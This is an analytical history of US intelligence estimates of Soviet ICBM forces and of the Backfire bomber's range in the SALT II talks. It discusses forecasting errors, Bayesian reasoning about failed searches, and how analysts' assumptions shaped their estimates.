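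The State Department's intelligence director dissented on different grounds. He wanted the June 1961 estimate to give both the probable force and the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers. Otherwise, he argued, policymakers could not tell which larger forces they could safely rule out. His maximum was fifty times the real figure, but he wanted it labeled as a worst case and printed next to a best estimate, so that readers could see which they were using.

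British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans. They estimated Soviet ICBMs better than the Americans did, but medium-range missiles poorly. A lack of evidence therefore cannot fully explain the American ICBM figures, and the assumptions used to fill the gaps must also have mattered. The British method was not better in general, since it did poorly on medium-range missiles. Those were the missiles that threatened Britain, and perhaps each country's analysts did worst on the missiles that could reach their own country, though two cases are too few to show this.

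### The pause in testing

By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs and had not fired one for some time, though it was still testing plenty of shorter-range missiles. Air Force analysts took the pause to mean that the ICBM worked and the Soviet Union had moved from testing it to building it, while others thought the program was in trouble.

Some Air Force officers suspected that the pause in Soviet testing had never happened and that the CIA was missing tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, took this suspicion to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force. Convair made the Atlas ICBM, and in its experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was operational. Six tests by August 1958 were far too few if the Soviet Union was going to have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, so Lanphier concluded that the CIA's count must be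 wrong.

His arithmetic was good, but it equally supported the conclusion that the forecast was wrong. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same American radar in Turkey could detect.

The tests resumed, and 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings that DCI Allen Dulles reported in January 1960 had taken place in 1959. This counts against the Air Force's reading, since a country that had finished developing a missile would have less reason to fire so many more, although some firings could have been for training crews. The test record does not fit well with serious trouble in the program either, since about 80 percent of the ICBMs launched between mid-1957 and mid-1960 performed reliably in flight. Failures before launch might have pointed to such trouble, but Dulles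 admitted that the CIA learned little about those.

According to Stoertz, analysts later concluded that some time in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and keep developing better missiles. This gave them a third explanation for the pause in testing. A slow test program would make sense for a missile the Soviets did not plan to build in large numbers, but there is no proof that this decision caused the pause.

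The slow pace of testing did change one judgment. In November 1958, a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had counted 10 tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15 more. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate," and the agencies stopped describing it as a possible crash program.

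The panel still expected wide deployment of the SS-6, because the tests were continuing and there was no sign of a successor. Other analysts had earlier taken the opposite evidence, a halt in testing, as a sign of production. Analysts could not tell from the tests how many missiles the Soviet Union meant to deploy, so they had to find the launch sites.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

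In early 1960 an interagency group began checking about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be building ICBM sites. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four others as possible. It judged most of the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

Inlow worked out what analysts should have been seeing if the Soviet Union were building 500 operational missiles on the forecast schedule. He estimated that the work would require many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as half a million. Analysts could explain the missing launch sites by the large areas that U-2 aircraft had never photographed, but they found it much harder to explain why there was no sign of the workers and factories.

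A failed search counts as evidence to the extent that it would probably have succeeded if the thing were there. Bayes' rule puts this into a formula:

odds of a large force after the search = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the force is large ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is small)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an analyst sees an 80 percent chance of a large force with 12 launch complexes and a 20 percent chance of a small force with one. (The June 1961 estimate implied 10 to 15 complexes.) Suppose also that the search has a 10 percent chance of finding any given complex, independently of the others. The chance of missing all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and the chance of missing the small force's only complex is 0.9. If the search finds nothing, the odds of a large force fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56 percent.

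| Chance of finding any one complex | Chance of missing all 12 | Chance of missing a single one | Probability of a large force after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 98% | 76% |
| 10% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 70% | 7% |

The agencies in effect disagreed about whether deployed Soviet missiles would have been detected. The Air Force stressed Soviet secrecy and the unphotographed territory, which suggested that missiles could have been missed. The Army and Navy stressed how big and clumsy the missile was, which suggested that it would have been seen. In June 1961 they held that the "near absence of evidence" strengthened their case. The main text of NIE 11-8-61 took neither side and left open whether so little had been found because coverage was poor or because there was little to find.

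The example assumes that the complexes were located independently of one another. If the Soviet Union had put all 12 in one region that no aircraft had photographed, they would have been nearly as hard to find as one, and analysts would have learned almost nothing from the failed search. It therefore mattered where they had looked as well as how much ground they had covered. Bird and Bird write, correctly, that proof would have required full coverage of every potential site, but the table shows that much less coverage should change an estimate.

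The Air Force counted six areas with reasonably good evidence of ICBMs and about 20 more under study. It conceded that some might be mistakes, but argued that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them." This reasoning was also weak, because if a new area replaced every one that analysts ruled out, no search could lower the total.

The June 1961 estimate also included the figures needed for a better answer. Its drafters judged that direct evidence supported a minimum of two to four sites, and thought four to six launchers per site most likely, which gives 8 to 24 launchers. They published 50 to 100 after adding an allowance for what they had probably missed and for the pace they sensed in the program. Three months later they cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

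### Boasts, leaks and the 1960 election

Khrushchev wanted foreigners to believe he had a large missile force, and his claims found an audience among American politicians. Symington met Dulles in July and August 1958 and then handed President Eisenhower a letter warning that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower could not tell Symington about the U-2 flights or the radar in Turkey because they were secret. But he had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the aide's findings made him more confident in resisting a second alarm.

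In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, denied that there was a gap. He explained that the agencies now based their estimates on what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles to a hearing on 29 January 1960 to explain why the basis for the estimates had changed. Dulles replied that the agencies also had more evidence.

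The agencies were right to change the question, since the Soviets' capacity to build 500 missiles did not mean they would build that many. But the senators had some reason to be suspicious, because the lower figures depended on a judgment about Soviet goals and Dulles had little evidence about those goals to show them.

Few participants in the public debate knew how much the agencies disagreed. Symington and most other Democrats heard mainly the Air Force's numbers. Strategists at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, did too, because contractors stopped receiving NIEs after 1958. They tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered low, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50. John Kennedy, one of the senators who had attacked Eisenhower's defense policy, won the presidency in November 1960 while the size of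 the Soviet missile force was still in dispute.

Stoertz later argued that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it. The public had seen Sputnik, and critics compared secret forecasts of Soviet forces with published American plans. This is partly a defense of his own profession, but Sputnik would have caused alarm even if the NIEs had not supplied the numbers.

### Corona and Penkovsky

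A U-2 flight might have settled the matter in 1960, but the Soviet Union shot the aircraft down on 1 May as it was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Parkinson and Potter believe its pictures would have identified launchers at both sites.

Satellites took over that August, when the first successful mission in the CIA's Corona program returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though with less detail. In December another mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time. As coverage grew over the next several months, interpreters found that many suspected sites had nothing to do with ICBMs or were in an early stage of construction.

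Analysts were meanwhile learning that the SS-6 had successors. In October 1960 a new missile blew up at the test range and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow attributed his death to an air crash. CIA analysts pieced together the real cause from a burst of flights to the range, a three-month halt in launches and later reports from agents. When tests resumed in early 1961, four of the first ten ICBMs failed to reach the target area. The analysts thought the cause might be inexperienced crews, redesigned parts or a new missile. Soviet crews were in fact testing two new missiles, the SS-7 and the SS-8. The SS-7 was smaller than the SS-6 and could be kept fueled, so it was much better suited to wide deployment.

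In April 1961 Colonel Penkovsky, the CIA's source in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American intelligence officers for the first time. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. A footnote in the June estimate matches his account, citing senior Soviet officers who dismissed the claim of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk."

The agencies already had Penkovsky's report when they published their estimate of 50 to 100, but he was only one source and was repeating what other officers had said. The estimate fell to 10 to 25 after Corona photographs from June and July showed two ICBM complexes and the Hyland panel reviewed all the evidence again. This sequence suggests that the photographs did more than Penkovsky's report to change the estimate, though his report had given analysts a reason to trust the photographs that showed no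 missiles.

NIE 11-8/1-61, issued on 21 September 1961, ended the argument for everyone except the Air Force, which still expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 while it waited for the new missiles. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicize the gap, reported the new figures in the *Washington Post*.

Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because it was directing its whole economy to building them. It had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later, and by the mid-1960s US analysts were underestimating how many it would build.

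## Correcting an earlier error: the missile buildup that estimates missed, 1963 to 1969

By 1963 US agencies could count Soviet ICBM launchers almost exactly, yet their forecasts for the late 1960s were far too low. In October 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 launchers in mid-1970, but it had 1,371.

### Good counts and bad forecasts

In October 1963 the agencies issued NIE 11-8-63, published in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Analysts had identified 18 launch complexes with about 220 launchers, finished or under construction. They estimated that 90 to 95 launchers had been ready in mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Air Force wanted to add at least 10 percent for undiscovered launchers, but there were evidently very few.

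Photographs also helped analysts forecast the next two years. A hardened site took 22 to 24 months to build, so any silo that would be ready by mid-1965 was already under construction in mid-1963. The agencies forecast 230 to 320 deployed launchers for mid-1965, somewhat more than the 209 that Garthoff gives. Beyond two years there was nothing to photograph, so the forecast depended on what analysts thought Soviet leaders would decide.

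| Estimate | Date forecast | Launchers forecast | Air Force dissent | Launchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-62 | Mid-1967 | 300–600 | 700–800 | Nearly 700 |
| NIE 11-8-63 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | – | 858 |
| NIE 11-8-64 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 600–900 | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-65 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | – | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-65 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | – | 1,601 |
| NIE 11-8-66 | Mid-1971 | 800–1,100 | – | About 1,450 |
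| NIE 11-8-66 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | – | 1,601 |
| NIE 11-8-67 | 1972 | 1,000–1,300 | – | 1,565 |

Most of these figures come from Garthoff. His count of 858 for mid-1969 looks too low, because he also says the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers during 1969, and the United States had more than 1,000. A higher count would mean the 1963 forecast was further off.

According to the editor's introduction to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies underestimated the force in the 1960s by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the decade before. But the worst underestimate was larger than the error for 1961, which was about 500 launchers. Even the top of the 1964 range was 671 too low. The later error was much smaller in proportion, since the Soviet Union ended up with only about twice as many launchers as the top of that range.

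### The assumption that Moscow wanted only enough

The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough to deter an American attack and would not try to match the United States. Both ends of their 1963 range, 400 and 700 launchers, rested on this assumption. They reasoned that 400 would keep the Soviet deterrent credible and leave money for the civilian economy, missile defenses and space. The Soviet Union might build 700 if its leaders also wanted to be better placed to strike first when an American attack seemed certain.

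They had some evidence for this view. Soviet crews had interrupted work on the launch sites in the summer and fall of 1962, Khrushchev was arguing for more civilian spending, and the Soviet Union had put up with a small, vulnerable ICBM force for years. A year later, the agencies stated more definitely in NIE 11-8-64 (reprinted in the CIA collection) that they did not think the Soviet Union was trying to equal the American total of intercontinental weapons. In 1965 they explicitly based their figures on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent."

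In 1963 the analysts roughly foresaw the SS-11, a missile about the size of the American Minuteman. They thought a new, smaller ICBM could enter service in hardened sites in 1966 or 1967, and the top of their range allowed for more than 200 launchers of some new type. The Soviet Union eventually built 1,030 launchers for the SS-11.

Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators did not expect the Soviet Union to seek parity, or rough equality, with the United States. They were right that a few hundred protected missiles could deter an attack. But the United States, whose main aim was also deterrence, had decided to build more than 1,000. The estimators could have expected Soviet leaders to want a similar margin of safety, and equal forces as a sign of equal political standing.

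The agencies may have missed this because of how they set out the choices. In a special estimate of November 1961, they listed three possible aims for the Soviet missile force: destroying American nuclear forces in a first strike, being able to hit cities and industry, or something in between. All three were military aims, and the list did not include seeking equality with the United States for its political value.

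The agencies issued the 1964 forecast on 8 October, six days before Khrushchev fell. The CIA editor credits Khrushchev's successors with ending his restraint on military spending, so perhaps nobody in Moscow had yet decided to build 1,371 launchers. That might excuse the 1964 forecast, but a year later the agencies raised their range for mid-1970 by only 100.

Another part of the underestimate came from 310 SS-11 launchers that, by the early 1970s, were assigned mainly to targets in Europe and Asia, although the missile could reach the United States. Without them, the 1975 total is 1,291, still well above the 500 to 1,000 forecast in 1965.

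The agencies gave up the assumption in stages. In 1966 they acknowledged that Soviet leaders might also want to limit damage to their own country in a war and to support their foreign policy, but still expected them to avoid provoking a larger American buildup. The Air Force dissented mildly, arguing that the Soviets wanted at least equal numbers. In September 1968 the agencies recognized that Soviet leaders attached great importance to parity, but added that "we do not know how they define it." They began to treat rough parity as the minimum Soviet goal in 1969, the year the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers.

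### Whether analysts were overcorrecting

The missile gap had embarrassed the agencies, and they may have lowered their later forecasts to avoid repeating it. The best evidence is a warning from Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who told Congress in January 1964 that "we have consistently overestimated Soviet ICBM strength" in recent years and asked it to remember this when considering the figures for 1967 to 1969. The midpoint of the forecast for 1967 was 120 launchers too low.

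McNamara supported his warning with three forecasts, made in 1959, 1960 and 1961. All three were for mid-1963, so they repeated one mistake and were weak evidence of which way the next forecast would err. He was also defending a budget against armed services that wanted more. In his annual statements in 1962 and 1963, he had not mentioned the missile gap, although the agencies had abandoned the idea in 1961.

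The 1963 forecast can be explained without any overcorrection. Whatever reasons the agencies gave, their figure for mid-1969 was close to a simple extension of the pace they expected through mid-1965. The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961, and the midpoint of the agencies' forecast for mid-1965 was 275, an increase of about 68 a year. Four more years at that rate would give 546 launchers in mid-1969, and the midpoint of the agencies' range for that date was 550.

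In 1962 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 700 to 800 launchers by mid-1967, which was closer to the actual number than the agreed range was. Its forecasts then moved toward those of the other agencies, and in the autumn of 1967 it accepted their figures, just as the Soviet force was growing fastest. The Air Force may have yielded to pressure to conform, or it may have responded reasonably to the accurate counts of 1963 to 1965, which had shown that its short-term figures were too high.

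Overcorrection therefore probably had some influence, but there is no direct evidence that an estimator lowered a number because of it. McNamara's warning is the closest evidence, but he used the estimates and did not draft them.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In the 1960s and early 1970s many critics of US defense policy believed that the Pentagon habitually exaggerated Soviet forces, built weapons to meet the exaggerated threat and so drove the arms race. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, attacked this belief in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He gave a fuller account of the evidence in a 1976 essay, included in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of his and his wife Roberta's work.

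Wohlstetter collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could find in the Defense Secretaries' annual statements to Congress from early 1962 to early 1972. He kept only those for dates up to mid-1972, which he could check. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly covered launchers already under construction. He chose the Secretaries' statements because they gave definite numbers and dates, carried official authority and served to justify the defense budget.

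In the 51 forecasts he found, the low end of the range never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high end reached it nine times. For submarine missiles, the midpoint was about three-quarters of the actual number. The Secretaries also kept predicting that the Soviet Union would retire bombers faster than it did.

Wohlstetter thought that Americans had attributed their own strategic ideas to the Soviet Union. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only the few hundred missiles needed to destroy American cities. He also noticed that officials and outside advisers took short pauses in construction as signs that the program was ending, when the Soviet Union might have been preparing a better missile. The interruption of 1962, like the testing pause of 1958, came before a larger program with better missiles.

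### How far the study holds up

One objection to Wohlstetter's choice of years is that a study beginning in 1955 would have included the bomber and missile gaps. He replied that even during the missile gap the agencies had underestimated medium- and intermediate-range missiles by about as much as they had overestimated ICBMs. The figures support his reply. In February 1960 the agencies expected 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually deployed 709. But those missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, so for anyone worried about an attack on the country, underestimating them did not offset the overestimate of ICBMs.

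The 51 forecasts are also not independent tests. They cover a few kinds of weapon in a single decade, and many are successive forecasts of the same future force. One wrong belief about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. The study disproves the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, but it cannot establish a lasting tendency to underestimate them.

The intelligence agencies' forecasts were no better than the Secretaries' figures, as the table of NIE forecasts shows. The CIA reviewed the NIEs in 1976 and 1989.

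Scoring the midpoint of a range is also questionable, because the agencies did not always offer it as their best guess. In 1963, for example, they considered other force levels within their range equally possible. A fairer test is whether the outcome fell inside the range. Most of the forecasts fail this test too, since 42 of the 51 outcomes were above the top of the range.

Wohlstetter also answered published critics. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that nobody believed the United States overestimated "invariably." He replied with quotations, including one in which Stone had used the word. Michael Nacht argued that the forecasts had improved with time, because the predicted totals came closer to the actual ones. Wohlstetter thought this improvement was an illusion. Suppose a rival adds 100 missiles every year and a forecaster always predicts that it will add 10. The predicted total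 is 10 against an actual 100 in the first year, and 910 against 1,000 in the tenth. The totals are proportionally much closer by then, but the forecaster is still missing 90 of each year's 100 new missiles.

The better measure is the predicted change divided by the actual change:

(launchers forecast − launchers already there) ÷ (launchers eventually counted − launchers already there)

The midpoint of the 1964 NIE's forecast was 550, an increase of 341 from the starting number of 209. That was 29 percent of the actual increase of 1,162. Wohlstetter also allowed for launchers under construction, and found that the Secretaries typically predicted about a third of the change.

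His further claim that the forecasts were getting worse is weaker. By his own tests, the yearly errors show no significant trend from 1965 on, although the forecasts remained much too low. The same formula gives about 50 percent for the 1967 NIE, but some of that improvement reflects silos that analysts could already see under construction.

### Forecasting after a large miss

Wohlstetter warned in 1976 that it would be unfortunate to swing from understatement to overstatement. Garthoff believes that by then the low forecasts of the 1960s were contributing to a new alarm about Soviet missiles. Some members of the president's intelligence advisory board were also pressing for an outside review.

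After a large error, a forecaster should find out which step failed before changing the forecast. In the missile gap, the agencies had both miscounted existing launchers and misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. Satellite photographs corrected the count, but the agencies then replaced one guess about Soviet aims with another, and better photographs could not make the new guess more reliable.

Forecasters should also work out what happens if their main assumption is wrong. In 1964 that would have meant adding a case in which the Soviet Union matched the American force, with at least 1,000 launchers. Analysts could have called this case unlikely and still warned their readers about it. A range can also be too wide, however. Garthoff considers the agencies' 1970 range of alternative forces, from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers, too broad to be of much use.

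A narrower forecast is safer if forecasters also state what rate of construction would disprove it. To reach the top of the 1964 range, the Soviet Union needed to add only about 85 launchers a year. Between the autumns of 1966 and 1967 it added 380. Each took about a year and a half to build, so crews must have begun most of them by the spring of 1966. If the agencies had agreed in 1964 to drop the assumption behind their forecast once new construction went well above 85 launchers a year, they would have had to do so, based on the photographs, before they wrote the October 1966 estimate. They raised their forecast that month, to 800 to 1,100 launchers by mid-1971, but still expected the buildup to slow down. McNamara predicted the same in January 1968, as did his successor, Clark Clifford, a year later.

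## Judging what an aircraft can do: the Backfire range dispute in SALT II

By the 1970s US analysts could count Soviet bombers from satellite photographs, but they still had to work out what each new aircraft could do. They argued for years about the Tu-22M, a supersonic, twin-engine, swing-wing bomber that the West called the Backfire. In December 1976 the CIA and the State Department put its range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, and the Air Force put it at 5,400. The lower estimates implied a bomber for use against Europe, China and ships at sea, while the Air Force's estimate meant it could also attack the United States and then fly on to land elsewhere.

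### Why the range mattered to the treaty

In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a second SALT treaty. Each side could have a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers, but they did not settle what counted as a heavy bomber. A negotiating history published by Aerospace Corporation (2021) lists the Backfire as one of the two main disputes of 1975, along with cruise missiles.

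The Soviet Union had a strong reason to keep the Backfire out of the treaty total. In June 1979 it declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine missile launchers and 156 heavy bombers, or 2,504 in all, according to treaty documents reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The treaty's ceiling was 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, so the Soviet Union already had to give up about 250 launchers or bombers. If the Backfire counted, the Soviet Union would have to give up one more for every Backfire it kept. By 1979 it had built about 130 Backfires and was adding 30 a year.

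The finished treaty's definition of a "heavy" bomber, reprinted in *1979 SALT II* (1979), covered the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Bear and Bison, and any future type that could do their job as well or better. It set no minimum range. During the talks, American negotiators had likewise compared the Backfire with an existing bomber, the Bison, and their case that the two were comparable depended mainly on the Backfire's range.

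### From photographs to a range

Engineers estimate an aircraft's range with the Breguet equation, named after a French aircraft designer. For a jet it is:

range = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ fuel consumption) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight the wings hold up for each pound of air resistance. Fuel consumption is the fuel burned per hour for each pound of thrust. The starting weight includes the fuel, the final weight excludes it, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The logarithm reflects the fact that each extra ton of fuel adds a little less range than the one before, because the aircraft has to carry the added weight.

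Photographs helped with some of these terms. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, American satellites of the mid-1970s could show details smaller than 30 centimeters. Interpreters measured the Backfire's fuselage, compared it with aircraft of known size parked nearby, and calculated how much space it had inside for fuel. The CIA's photographic center also had a three-dimensional model of the aircraft built from detailed specifications. But photographs from above could not show how much of the space held fuel tanks or how much fuel the engines burned. For that, analysts needed observed flights, intercepted signals or assumptions.

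The fuel load shows how much one assumption could change the range estimate. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) collected published Western figures, which gave the Backfire 150,110 pounds of fuel and a maximum takeoff weight of 270,000 pounds. In 1992 a fact sheet from Tupolev, the aircraft's designer, put the fuel load at 54 metric tons, or about 119,000 pounds. If the aircraft weighs 120,000 pounds with empty tanks, the logarithm in the range equation is ln(270,000 ÷ 120,000), or 0.81, with the published fuel load and ln(239,000 ÷ 120,000), or 0.69, with Tupolev's. Overstating the fuel by 26 percent therefore overstates the range by about 18 percent.

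Errors in several terms multiply. If an analyst sets the lift-to-drag ratio, the engines' efficiency and the logarithm each 10 percent too favorably, the estimated range is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times the true figure. *The Space Review* gives the Backfire's actual range, as it became known after the Cold War, as 3,700 nautical miles. Three errors of 10 percent would raise that to about 4,900, and three of about 13 percent would raise it to the Air Force's 5,400.

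When analysts make independent errors, some of them usually cancel out. Errors add up when analysts pick the generous value every time. Each choice can look reasonable to a reviewer who checks it alone, so an estimate can become a worst case without anyone deciding to produce one.

In early 1977 Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, journalists at the British magazine *Flight International*, estimated the Backfire's fuel capacity without secret evidence. They traced a grainy published photograph of the aircraft in flight and drew a plan from it. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could hold little fuel, and that the tanks could not extend forward to the cockpit because almost all the fuel would then sit ahead of the center of gravity and the aircraft would become unbalanced as the fuel burned. Their estimate was 50 tons, within 8 percent of the figure Tupolev later gave.

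### The competing estimates

For the first few years, most Western estimates agreed that the Backfire had a long range. The CIA then commissioned a new analysis, with work by the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, and sharply cut its range estimate. Team B, the panel of outside critics, summarized the competing estimates in its report, published as CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976).

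| Source of estimate | Range (nautical miles) | Radius, out and back (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Early US analysis, before the redesigned Backfire B | 4,775–5,200 | – |
| Most US agencies, as Team B reported in 1976 | 5,200 | 2,800 |
| New CIA analysis, 1976 | – | 1,850–2,100 |
| CIA and State, December 1976 | 3,525–4,150 | – |
| Air Force, December 1976 | 5,400 | – |
| General Trusov of the Soviet SALT delegation | 5,000 | 2,160 |
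| Brezhnev, telling Ford it had half the Bison's range | – | 1,600, by US figures for the Bison |
| Figure given after the Cold War | 3,700 | – |

The Soviet figures were little help. A Soviet general had given a longer range than the CIA's, and Brezhnev had implied a shorter one.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) eventually moved its estimate toward the CIA's. MiGFlug's *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough*, a post on a commercial aviation blog, reports that the DIA first estimated a radius of about 5,000 kilometers and later cut it to about 4,000, and that the CIA's later estimate was 3,360 to 3,960 kilometers. The blog is weak evidence for the exact numbers. If they are right, the DIA's final estimate was just above the top of the CIA's range and matched the radius General Trusov had given, 4,000 kilometers (2,160 nautical miles).

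### From a range to a mission

The Breguet equation gives the distance an aircraft can cover if it cruises efficiently until its tanks are empty. A bomber on a real mission covers less because it carries weapons, keeps some fuel in reserve and may fly low or dash at supersonic speed to get past defenses. The same blog gives Tupolev's claimed combat radius for early Backfires as 2,200 kilometers, about a third of the 6,800-kilometer range reported after the Cold War.

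The next table compares the 1976 estimates with the shortest distances over the earth's surface for some possible attacks. It assumes high, subsonic flight with no refueling, no detours and no fuel reserve, so it overstates what the aircraft could do.

| Route | Distance (nautical miles) | CIA and State, 3,525–4,150 | Air Force, 5,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murmansk to New York, one way | 3,500 | Just | Yes |
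| Murmansk to New York, then on to Havana | 4,600 | No | Yes |
| Murmansk to New York and back | 7,000 | No | No |
| Anadyr, near Alaska, to Seattle, one way | 2,150 | Yes | Yes |
| Anadyr to Seattle and back | 4,300 | Not quite | Yes |

The agencies disagreed most about missions in which the crew would survive. Everyone accepted that a Backfire could reach some American targets if it took off from the Arctic or flew one way. In the December 1976 estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, the CIA and the State Department called the bomber's capability against the United States without refueling "marginal," while the DIA and the Air Force called it "significant."

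Aerial refueling could make the dispute over the Backfire's unrefueled range irrelevant. Every Backfire that analysts had seen by 1976 carried a refueling probe, and Team B calculated that two refuelings would give even the shortest-range version a radius of more than 3,000 nautical miles. It also pointed out that the United States counted on refueling for its own FB-111, which the Air Force planned to use against the Soviet Union even though its unrefueled radius was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

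This was a good argument against judging a bomber by its unrefueled range, but the Air Force had tankers for the FB-111 and the Soviet Union had very few for the Backfire. Team B acknowledged the shortage, along with the short flights and limited refueling practice that analysts had observed. But it argued that the Soviet Union was working on a tanker version of the Il-76 transport and could build a sizable fleet fairly quickly. The comparison also complicated the American position at SALT, since the United States was trying to keep the FB-111 out of the count.

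### Who was accused of choosing the assumptions

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, wanted to know why the CIA's new range estimate was so much lower than everyone else's. North American Rockwell, General Dynamics, the Royal Air Force and the Air Force's own Foreign Technology Division had all found longer ranges.

In August 1976 the CIA replied that the earlier studies had started from the same assumptions: that fuel filled most of the available space, that the Backfire had an uprated version of the engine in the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that its aerodynamics were ideal at takeoff and in cruise. All of these lengthened the estimated range, and according to the CIA new intelligence contradicted them. If the CIA was right, the agreement among the four studies was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same wrong assumptions could have skewed them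 all.

Some of the evidence is still secret. Markings on the CIA's reply indicate that it drew on satellite photographs and intercepted communications, and Team B reported that an analysis behind the low figure used twelve Backfire flights. Keegan and the CIA also disagreed about the effect of design changes they could both see. Keegan argued that the redesigned Backfire B would fly farther because it had a larger wing and lacked the first model's bulky pods. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study, which found that the larger wing's extra drag canceled the benefit.

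That summer the dispute reached the newspapers, and critics charged that the CIA had slanted its estimate to help the administration get a treaty. CIA Director George Bush forwarded one such column to the White House with a note preserved in CIA's *Reckless Concession*. He assumed the column came from a leak and wrote that this kind of thing "makes me want to climb a wall."

The timing gave the critics some reason for suspicion. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had told reporters right after Vladivostok that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber, and a shorter range estimate supported that claim. But the CIA's internal chronology records that the other agencies had known of the new analysis since April 1975, and the United States was still officially arguing in the talks that the aircraft should count. The lower estimate made that position harder to defend. Croker reports that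 the disagreement between the CIA and the DIA persuaded the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, that his case was weak. There is no direct evidence that anyone told the CIA what range to find.

The Air Force faced a similar accusation. Sweetman later recalled that a McDonnell Douglas engineer, whose team had done the CIA's work and found numbers close to Sweetman's own, told him that Keegan had threatened to interfere with the company's F-15 fighter contract unless the team changed its results. The engineer said the head of the company refused. This secondhand account from an engineer Sweetman does not name cannot prove that Keegan made the threat.

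Sources also disagree about who hired McDonnell Douglas. Robert Clark, who wrote a textbook on intelligence analysis, says the CIA and the Air Force hired separate teams at the company, which reached different answers. *The Space Review* found no evidence of an Air Force team. Croker, however, reports that the DIA asked McDonnell Douglas in California for a study, in addition to the company's work in St. Louis. Clark may therefore have been right about the two teams but wrong about which military agency hired the second.

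In August 1976, a Navy officer on the intelligence staff wrote, fairly, that the evidence was inconclusive, the methods were complicated, and "the answers one gets are determined to a large extent by the assumptions."

### How the negotiators settled it

The United States first tried to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. In early 1975 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger questioned a group of experts for seven hours and could not talk them out of calling it one. That March the American delegation in Geneva put it on its draft list of heavy bombers, which the Soviet draft had left out. In January 1976 Kissinger offered Brezhnev two compromises, and Brezhnev refused both. Under the first, only Backfires built from then on would have counted. Under the second, the Soviet Union could have had up to 275 until 1982, with no limit afterward.

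By then Brezhnev had personally assured Ford that the Backfire could not be used against the United States, and he took further demands as a challenge to his word. Under President Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown cared more about protecting American cruise missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were soon alone in insisting that the Backfire count toward the treaty's limits. American negotiators settled for a written Soviet promise outside the treaty.

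Brezhnev handed Carter the Soviet statement on the Backfire in Vienna on 16 June 1979. It called the aircraft a medium-range bomber (a "medium bomber" in Croker's copy) and said the Soviet government did not intend to give it "the capability of operating at intercontinental distances." The Soviet government promised not to extend the bomber's radius so that it could strike American territory, and not to give it that ability in any other way, including by refueling in flight. It also promised not to raise production above the current rate. *The Space Review* describes the statement as an agreement to remove the refueling probes, but the text does not mention probes.

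The statement did not give the production rate either. Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that it was 30 a year, but Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko would not answer. After an angry session the next day, Brezhnev confirmed the figure aloud. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

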